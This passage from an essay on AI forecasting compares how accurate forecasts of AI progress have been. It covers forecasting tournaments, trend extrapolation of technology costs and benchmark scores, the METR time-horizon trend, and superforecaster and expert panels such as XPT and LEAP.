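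Prieto also checked whether the actual numbers tended to fall high or low within the forecast ranges. He found no sign of bias across all the questions together, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that could be chance. Prieto doubts that some of these measures are very informative about AI. For example, the list of the world's top 500 supercomputers mostly covers machines that run numerical simulations.

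The size of the crowd made no detectable difference. Each question had roughly 25 to 100 forecasters, which is probably past the point where adding more people helps much.

Prieto found no relationship between the log score and the horizon, measured from a question's closing to its resolution. This is limited evidence that accuracy holds steady, because the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to +0.002 per day, or about ±0.7 per year. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of 0.7 for each additional year, enough to eliminate the entire average score. The resolved questions also reached only about two years ahead, so longer horizons remain untested.

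The tournament asked some questions about several dates, which allows a fairer comparison because the subject stays the same. This is how far the median forecast for the number of new preprints exceeded the actual number:

| Field | About 4 months ahead | About 10 months ahead | About 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and interpretability | −1% | 3% | 18% |
| Few-shot learning (from few examples) | 0% | 10% | 9% |
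| Reinforcement learning (from rewards) | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Computer vision | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Language processing | 13% | 19% | 23% |

In every field, the error was larger at two years than at four months. The five fields aren't independent evidence, since forecasters seem to have expected rapid growth in all of them and growth slowed. The four-month questions were also easier, because two of the six months they covered had already passed when the questions closed. Still, errors grew with the horizon, as they usually do, and the test across all 69 questions wasn't sensitive enough to detect it.

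A larger error doesn't always produce a worse score. Forecasters expected the best graphics card to deliver about 63 points of performance per dollar in June 2021 and 69 in January 2022. Card prices jumped, and the actual figures were 41 and 23. The error was about twice as large for January, but the June forecast got the worse log score (−8.07 against −5.67) because forecasters had been more confident about it.

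### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, began a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether systems can recognise images altered to fool them, and Something Something v2 tests video recognition.

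| Benchmark | Date | Median forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH | June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| MATH | June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MMLU | June 2023 | 72.5% (made in July 2022) | 86.4% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |

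The other forecasts date from 2021. The 94.8% comes from Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, which resolved in January 2025. The two "at least" entries follow from earlier results, because the best score to date can't decrease.

In the first year, the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Prizes averaged only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

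The error in the MATH forecasts did not grow steadily with the horizon. It was 38 percentage points after one year, 49 after two and at least 43 after four. Most of the error appeared in the first year, and the 100% ceiling on scores limited how much it could grow after that. Forecasters expected the score to pass 50% in 2025, but it did so in 2022, three years earlier.

Luck also played a large part in the one-year result. Google published the 50.3% score on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If the paper had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked too optimistic. The forecast for 2023 would have been wrong either way. A short horizon can therefore make a forecast's score more sensitive to a publication date, even if it makes the future easier to foresee.

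Forecasts made in 2022 for the following June did better than the earlier ones. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters included the MATH result in their range but missed badly on MMLU again. Both rounds of forecasts looked about a year ahead on the same benchmarks, so the horizon can't explain the large change in accuracy.

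### Separating the horizon from everything else

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, found that the effect of horizon on accuracy depends on which forecasts are compared. It used data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. Across all forecasts, those made closer to resolution were more accurate on Metaculus but not on PredictionBook. The difference in accuracy between short-running and long-running questions was unclear on Metaculus and absent on PredictionBook. Within a single question, forecasts on both sites became more accurate as resolution approached.

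Only the comparison between forecasts on the same question holds the subject fixed. Much of the improvement it shows may come from the last few weeks before a question closes, when the answer is becoming obvious, so it gives little evidence about whether a ten-year forecast is much worse than a five-year one. Another way to adjust for difficulty is to compare each forecast's score with the average on its question. Earlier forecasts then do worse on both sites, but the correlation with the forecast horizon is very small.

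An older tally of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions shows how quickly evidence becomes scarce as the forecast horizon lengthens. It gives Brier scores for the Metaculus prediction, which combines forecasts by giving more weight to users with good records, and for the community prediction, which combines them more simply.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Metaculus prediction | Community prediction | AI questions | Metaculus prediction, AI | Community prediction, AI |
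|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.142 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.119 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.107 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0 | – | – |

On AI questions, the community prediction was less accurate at longer horizons, and at one year it was no better than a coin flip. The weighted prediction was more accurate at longer horizons, which is unlikely to be a real effect. There were only 13 questions at one year and one at three years, so neither pattern is strong evidence. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* similarly concludes from the eight questions at five years that the site's record doesn't yet show how reliable its long-range forecasts are.

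The rows also contain different questions. A question that was open for only six months can't appear in the one-year row, so each step down the table drops short-lived questions, such as those about next month's product release. The remaining questions, such as those about elections or long research programmes, are an unusual set.

Grading too early also biases long-range results the most, because the long-range questions that have already resolved include too many where the predicted event happened early. Questions about a number on a fixed date, like those in the Metaculus tournament, avoid this problem, but they can't be graded until that date.

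Forecasts with different horizons are hard to compare when they resolve at different times. In the Metaculus tournament, the four-month forecasts resolved in mid-2021 and the two-year forecasts in early 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the field. A difference in accuracy could reflect the longer horizon or the unusual events of 2022. To separate the two effects, people would have to forecast the same measures one, two, five and ten years ahead, and repeat this from many starting years. Trend models are easier to test this way because researchers can run them from any past year with data.

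Forecasting errors on AI benchmarks also seem to run in the opposite direction from usual. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that Metaculus and PredictionBook users overestimated the chance that questions would resolve yes, and that this bias seemed to grow with the time remaining. If yes usually means that something new happens, people generally expect too much change at longer range, but they mostly expected too little on the AI benchmarks of 2021 to 2023. A correction that improves long-range forecasts in general could therefore make benchmark forecasts worse.

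Newer AI forecasts don't yet show how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the 2025 AI Digest survey, which looked only one year ahead. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions that one forecaster made in mid-January for the rest of the year. By early March, the forecast for the length of software task that AI can complete half the time already looked clearly too low. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed by the summer, though on rereading the forecaster found the case more ambiguous. Such early misses are evidence about the speed of progress in 2026, but a forecast that fails within two months can't show how much accuracy declines over longer horizons.

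## Forecasting by extending a trend

A trend forecast extends something's past rate of change into the future. Once someone has chosen the rule for doing this, applying it takes no further judgement, so researchers can test it on the past. For example, they use only data up to 1990 to forecast the value for 1995, compare the forecast with the actual value, and repeat this from every other year on record. This method, called hindcasting, produces thousands of scored forecasts at many horizons, which no panel of experts could supply, but whoever picks the rule still knows roughly how history went.

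### Technology costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. They hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. One rule is the general form of Moore's law, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another is Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

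Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. The two laws are nearly equivalent for most of these technologies because their production grew exponentially. A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), shows that when one law's forecast is too high, the other's usually is too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right. A close fit to past data is also weak evidence that a rule can forecast. One rule that combined both laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

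Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated costs as a random walk to find out how fast forecast errors grow. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes from its previous value by an average amount plus a random shock. The forecaster takes the logarithm of the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for each year ahead.

Such a forecast goes wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has also estimated the average yearly change from limited data, so any mistake in it multiplies with every year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond derive:

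Expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The expected squared error is measured in multiples of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated average. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate the size of the shocks too. Six annual observations contain five changes, so m = 5 and the fraction is 4/2 = 2. The expected squared error is then 2 × (1 + 0.2) = 2.4 at one year, 2 × (4 + 3.2) = 14.4 at four years and 2 × (10 + 20) = 60 at ten.

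Taking square roots gives the typical error shown in the table. The table also shows this error as a ratio between forecast and actual cost, for a technology whose shocks are about 15% a year, as they were for solar panels.

| Forecast horizon | Expected squared error | Typical error | Typical ratio with 15% shocks | Typical error with 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
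| 4 years | 14.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 60 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

When a trend is estimated from only five past yearly changes, the typical forecast error at ten years is five times the error at one year. Beyond five years, error in the estimated average change adds more to the forecast error than new shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because one year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another. A version of the model that allows for this matched the data well. Errors shrank as the forecaster used more history, up to the 16 past changes that were the most used in their main comparison.

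These results make trend forecasting look a little more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and used the full record to remove the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to remove. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by more than half in an average year, and its shocks were nearly as large as the trend.

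Hindcasts alone can't show whether trend models forecast better than experts. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from both with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. This is better evidence than the poor grade for RAND's 1964 panel, because here both methods forecast the same costs.

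Six related technologies are a small sample. CMCC, one of the research centres involved, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that Meng's team warn against concluding that models usually outperform experts. For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than both the expert and the trend-based forecasts had predicted. Researchers have made a similar comparison for AI, between forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and simple algorithms.

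A trend model also needs past data, which new technologies lack. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how to use the cost trends of older technologies with similar designs instead. Experts match the designs by judging how complex each one is and how much it must be customised for each site, which they do reliably. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the ranges produced this way overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. Nobody has an equivalent set of older technologies for AGI.

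### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Benchmark scores need different treatment from costs, because no system can score above 100%. A straight line through the scores eventually passes that limit, and near the bottom it usually rises too slowly. Forecasters can avoid both problems by converting each score p to log-odds:

Log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They have no upper or lower limit, so a straight-line trend can continue indefinitely, and converting it back to percentages gives an S-shaped curve.

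A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, while a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, so the step from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as that one. Suppose a benchmark's best score goes from 2% to 4% in six months and the trend continues:

| Time after the 4% score | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 15% |
| 2 years | 12% | 42% |
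| 3 years | 16% | 75% |

Todd blames this effect for some forecasts that turned out much too low. One had AI scoring 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

But log-odds forecasts are fragile when scores are low. On a 100-question test, the difference between 2% and 4% is two questions. If the second score had been 3%, the same method would have predicted 14% two years later instead of 42%. The method also assumes that the remaining questions get harder in a regular way. If a benchmark contains a block of much harder questions, or some of its official answers are wrong, scores can stall well below 100%.

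### The METR trend

METR, a research nonprofit, avoids the 100% limit by measuring the length of tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, then had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's METR time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works.

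METR's longest measured time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues thought growth might have sped up since 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the possible new doubling time at four months. In January 2026, METR revised its measurements with more long tasks, and the doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days (METR, 2026).

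Later models provide a simple test of the two rates. In April 2025, METR measured a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Doubling every seven months would raise that to about 10 hours by September 2026, and doubling every four months would raise it to about 35 hours. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If "a work week" means about 40 hours at the usual 50% success rate, the four-month trend was nearly right and the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of four. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

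Another trend forecast from 2026 missed by more. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict the length of task that a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Their median forecast was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra probably manages 15 to 40 minutes already, and even the low end of that range is about twice the 2028 forecast.

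### What a forecasting panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest METR time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026 at 80% success, a stricter standard than 50% that gives shorter times. The best measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

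From 20 April to the end of the year is about 8.4 months. A trend forecast doubles the starting value once per doubling time:

Seven-month doubling: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

Four-month doubling: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours

The experts' median matches the result of extending the seven-month trend. They may have reached it another way, such as by expecting the recent trend to slow down.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It reached 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success, already above the public's median and within 20 minutes of the experts'. The question is about the year's best result, so the answer could not fall below that. Restarted from this measurement, the seven-month trend gives 6.7 hours by the end of December and the four-month trend gives 12. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thought in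 October that this was on track.

One new model therefore nearly doubled the forecast from the slower trend. Part of the reason is that measurements lag behind releases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing a model typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models. The 1.5-hour figure was for the best model METR had measured, and a better one may already have existed. If the starting point is two months out of date, a forecast based on a doubling every four months is about 30% too low.

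The panel also estimated when an AI would first reach 8 hours at 80% success. The median answer was 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the seven-month trend reaches 8 hours in September 2027 and the four-month trend in February 2027. Going from the experts' median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours during 2030 would mean one doubling every two and a half to three years. The experts' medians therefore imply that the seven-month trend would hold for eight months and then slow to about a quarter of its speed. The two medians may come from different people, but the accuracy of the 2026 forecast is clearly weak evidence about whether progress will slow afterwards.

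### Whether the tasks can still measure the best models

When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published an extended task set on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

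Long tasks are hard to measure partly because people have to do them first. METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier set and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every METR time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

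The trend is so steep that errors in the level have relatively little effect on forecast dates, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves a predicted date by about eight months on the seven-month trend and five months on the four-month trend. Even a tenfold error moves the date by less than two years. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because its effect grows with the forecast horizon, just as the τ²/m term does for costs.

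A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's method did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but their result means that some past doublings were easy, and it doesn't show whether future ones will be.

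### Which stretch of the past to extend

The evidence on costs favours using as much history as possible, because each added year makes the estimate of the average yearly change more accurate. That only works if the underlying rate is stable. If AI progress changed speed in 2024, the data from 2019 to 2023 describe a process that has ended. A forecaster who uses only the data since 2024 avoids this problem but has far fewer models to go on, and can mistake a run of strong releases for a new trend.

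The same choice arises for the cost of space launches, where a statistical test suggests that progress sped up around 2010. *From Sputnik to Starship* bases its main projection on growth since 2010 and adds others based on the last 10 and 30 years to show how much the choice matters.

In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster AI trend would last. Todd often put forecasts halfway between the two trends, and they were too slow because the faster one continued. Choosing the midpoint was reasonable given the uncertainty, and one outcome doesn't prove it wrong, but giving each trend a probability is better. On LEAP's question, a forecaster who thought both trends equally likely would have centred half of their probability on 3.4 hours and half on 6.4, giving a range wide enough for either.

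By late 2026 there was evidence of a further acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's internal information, found that its progress on an index combining many benchmarks had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and a comparison period that starts in March 2024.

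METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of this. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A short comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that the data in the published chart also fit a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. If so, a forecaster who counted the jump as part of the trend would overestimate future progress.

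If AI is speeding up AI research, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra's January forecast of the METR time horizon soon looked too low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the speedup in research by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and computing power. If computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Better AI would then speed up the work again, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This conclusion depends heavily on whether computing power for experiments becomes a bottleneck.

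How a forecaster treats acceleration matters more in longer-range forecasts. Suppose the METR time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of human work. That takes 5.6 doublings.

| Assumption | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling every seven months | about 40 months | around the start of 2030 |
| A doubling every four months | about 23 months | summer 2028 |
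| Four months at first, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last | about 18 months | early 2028 |

The third assumption leads to an infinite METR time horizon after 40 months, so it must fail at some point. A constant doubling time must fail eventually too, but the data can't show when. METR says it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling a lot. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore good evidence about the next doubling or two, but much weaker evidence about the fifth.

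There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Companies achieved some of that progress by devoting a growing share of their computing power to this training, and that share can't keep growing indefinitely. The method also works best where a computer can check the answer, so the trend may not carry over to other work.

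### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a perfect forecast of the METR time horizon would not predict general ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people read far too much into the chart, partly because its tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees that the tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, since they come with full instructions and automatic scoring. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the quality of the whole result. METR also found similar exponential trends in other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

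In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that temperature does, so claims that AI is accelerating or slowing down may reflect the scale more than the AI. This is a serious problem for extrapolating "capability" itself. It's less of a problem for forecasting whether an AI will complete a stated task, such as a particular kind of week-long project, because that forecast can be right or wrong whichever scale is used.

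Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated values were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The effect on forecast dates depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months if time horizons double every four months, or about three years if they double every seven. If the gap keeps widening, the delay has no fixed length, and forecasters can't use the benchmark trend to predict when AI will have the same ability in real work. Naam finds that the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October 2026, but four months of data are too few to estimate a rate of change with much confidence.

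## Superforecasters, AI experts and the public on the same questions

Extending a trend requires judgement about which past period to use and when growth will slow, so readers of AI timelines want to know whose judgement to trust. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions about world politics that resolve within a year. AI experts know the technology. The two groups' records can be compared only where both answered the same questions. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute allow this comparison, and both also surveyed the public.

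### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The usual count is 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts worked on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

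Some questions reached as far ahead as 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute could not wait for every outcome before rewarding participants. It paid bonuses to those who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants worked in teams, commented on each other's reasoning and could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

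By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how both groups did. On four questions about AI, they gave these probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
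| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark percentages most naturally mean the chance each group gave to AI scoring at least as high as it did. On that reading, a group whose median forecast exactly matched the result would show 50%, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was very good. The MATH and MMLU results fell at about the 79th and 75th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster sees results that high once in every four or five questions. For superforecasters, the same two results fell at about the 91st and 93rd percentiles.

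If the three benchmarks were independent and the superforecasters were well calibrated, all three results would come out this high relative to their forecasts about once in 700 times. For the experts, it would be about once in 40. But the benchmarks aren't independent, because the same few language models set the records on all of them. The three results therefore count against the superforecasters more than one miss would, but much less than a one-in-700 result would.

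### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

The Olympiad is an annual competition for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, though they all failed the hardest problem. A year later, several systems got a perfect score, according to Planned Obsolescence. Whether AI would win gold by 2025 is a yes-or-no question, so both scores apply directly. The last two columns show what the scores would have been if AI had not won gold by then.

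| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score without a gold | Log score without a gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 | 0.007 | −0.09 |
| A coin flip, 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.250 | −0.69 |

Superforecasters and AI experts both scored much worse on the gold medal question than a forecast of 50% would have. Their Brier scores are similar because both are close to the maximum of 1. The log score separates them more clearly. The experts gave the gold medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so this one result favours the experts' forecast by almost four to one.

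One result can't show that either group was miscalibrated, since about one in twelve events given an 8.6% chance should happen. The Olympiad question is also biased by early grading, because it asked for the year of AI's first gold and could only have resolved by mid-2025 if the medal came early. The benchmark results don't have this bias if the questions asked for scores on fixed dates.

### Equal accuracy overall

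Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes, yet the two groups were nearly equally accurate across the 38 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few questions, a modest difference in skill could easily have gone undetected.

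One reason is that AI benchmarks were a small part of the test. Many other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and the lower forecast scores better on those. Suppose the two groups had given their Olympiad forecasts, 2.3% and 8.6%, to a series of other events that did not happen. Each event would put the superforecasters ahead by about 0.007 on the Brier score, while the Olympiad put them behind by 0.119. They would make up the loss after about 17 such events, or about 20 by log score.

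The experts also lost ground on climate technology, where a readiness to expect rapid progress led to larger errors:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes a year | 0.60 million tonnes a year | 0.01 million tonnes a year |

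Superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and experts expected 60 times as much. The experts on hydrogen and the experts on AI were mostly different people, so the pattern doesn't come from one group's bias. It suggests that specialists in both fields expected faster progress than generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The equal overall scores don't reflect this difference, so they are a poor guide to how far to trust each group on AI.

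Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because the no-change rule scores almost perfectly when an unlikely event doesn't happen, and the trend rule works for things that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot, so its good average is not a reason to use it for AI.

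Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. This was far more than the difference between superforecasters and experts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. A median cancels individual errors but can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and on AI, most people in both groups erred in the same direction.

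Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile. Having either forecasting practice or subject knowledge therefore seems to make forecasts much more accurate than having neither. The tournament can't show which helps more on AI questions, because superforecasters and experts scored about the same overall and only four of the scored results above concern AI abilities.

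### The LEAP panel

LEAP, the institute's repeated survey, covers only AI and includes many more relevant experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. They chose people whom a policymaker might consult. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies, and the rest by doing very well on a public forecasting site.

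LEAP has surveyed its panel monthly since June 2025. For most quantities, respondents give a median, a low figure that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning. Half of the experts spent at least 44 minutes on a survey. The superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for the experts.

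The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP yet, so the evidence comes from individual questions whose outcomes have already overtaken the forecasts:

| Question | Experts' median | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by the end of 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
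| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by the end of 2030 | 33% | at least 33% |

The public's median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%. The experts' forecast was closer, but AI passed both figures more than four years early. Among the experts, 23% gave a median forecast of 90% or more.

Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey predicted the earlier part of this rise almost exactly. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and Epoch AI puts the result at 40.7%. The best score at the end of 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, was 24%. If the log-odds had kept rising at the 2025 rate, the score would have reached about 55% by late September 2026. It actually reached 94%, so the log-odds rose about four times as much in those nine months as in all of 2025. Much of the LEAP experts' error on this benchmark therefore comes from the acceleration in 2026, and forecasters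 extending the 2025 trend would also have missed it.

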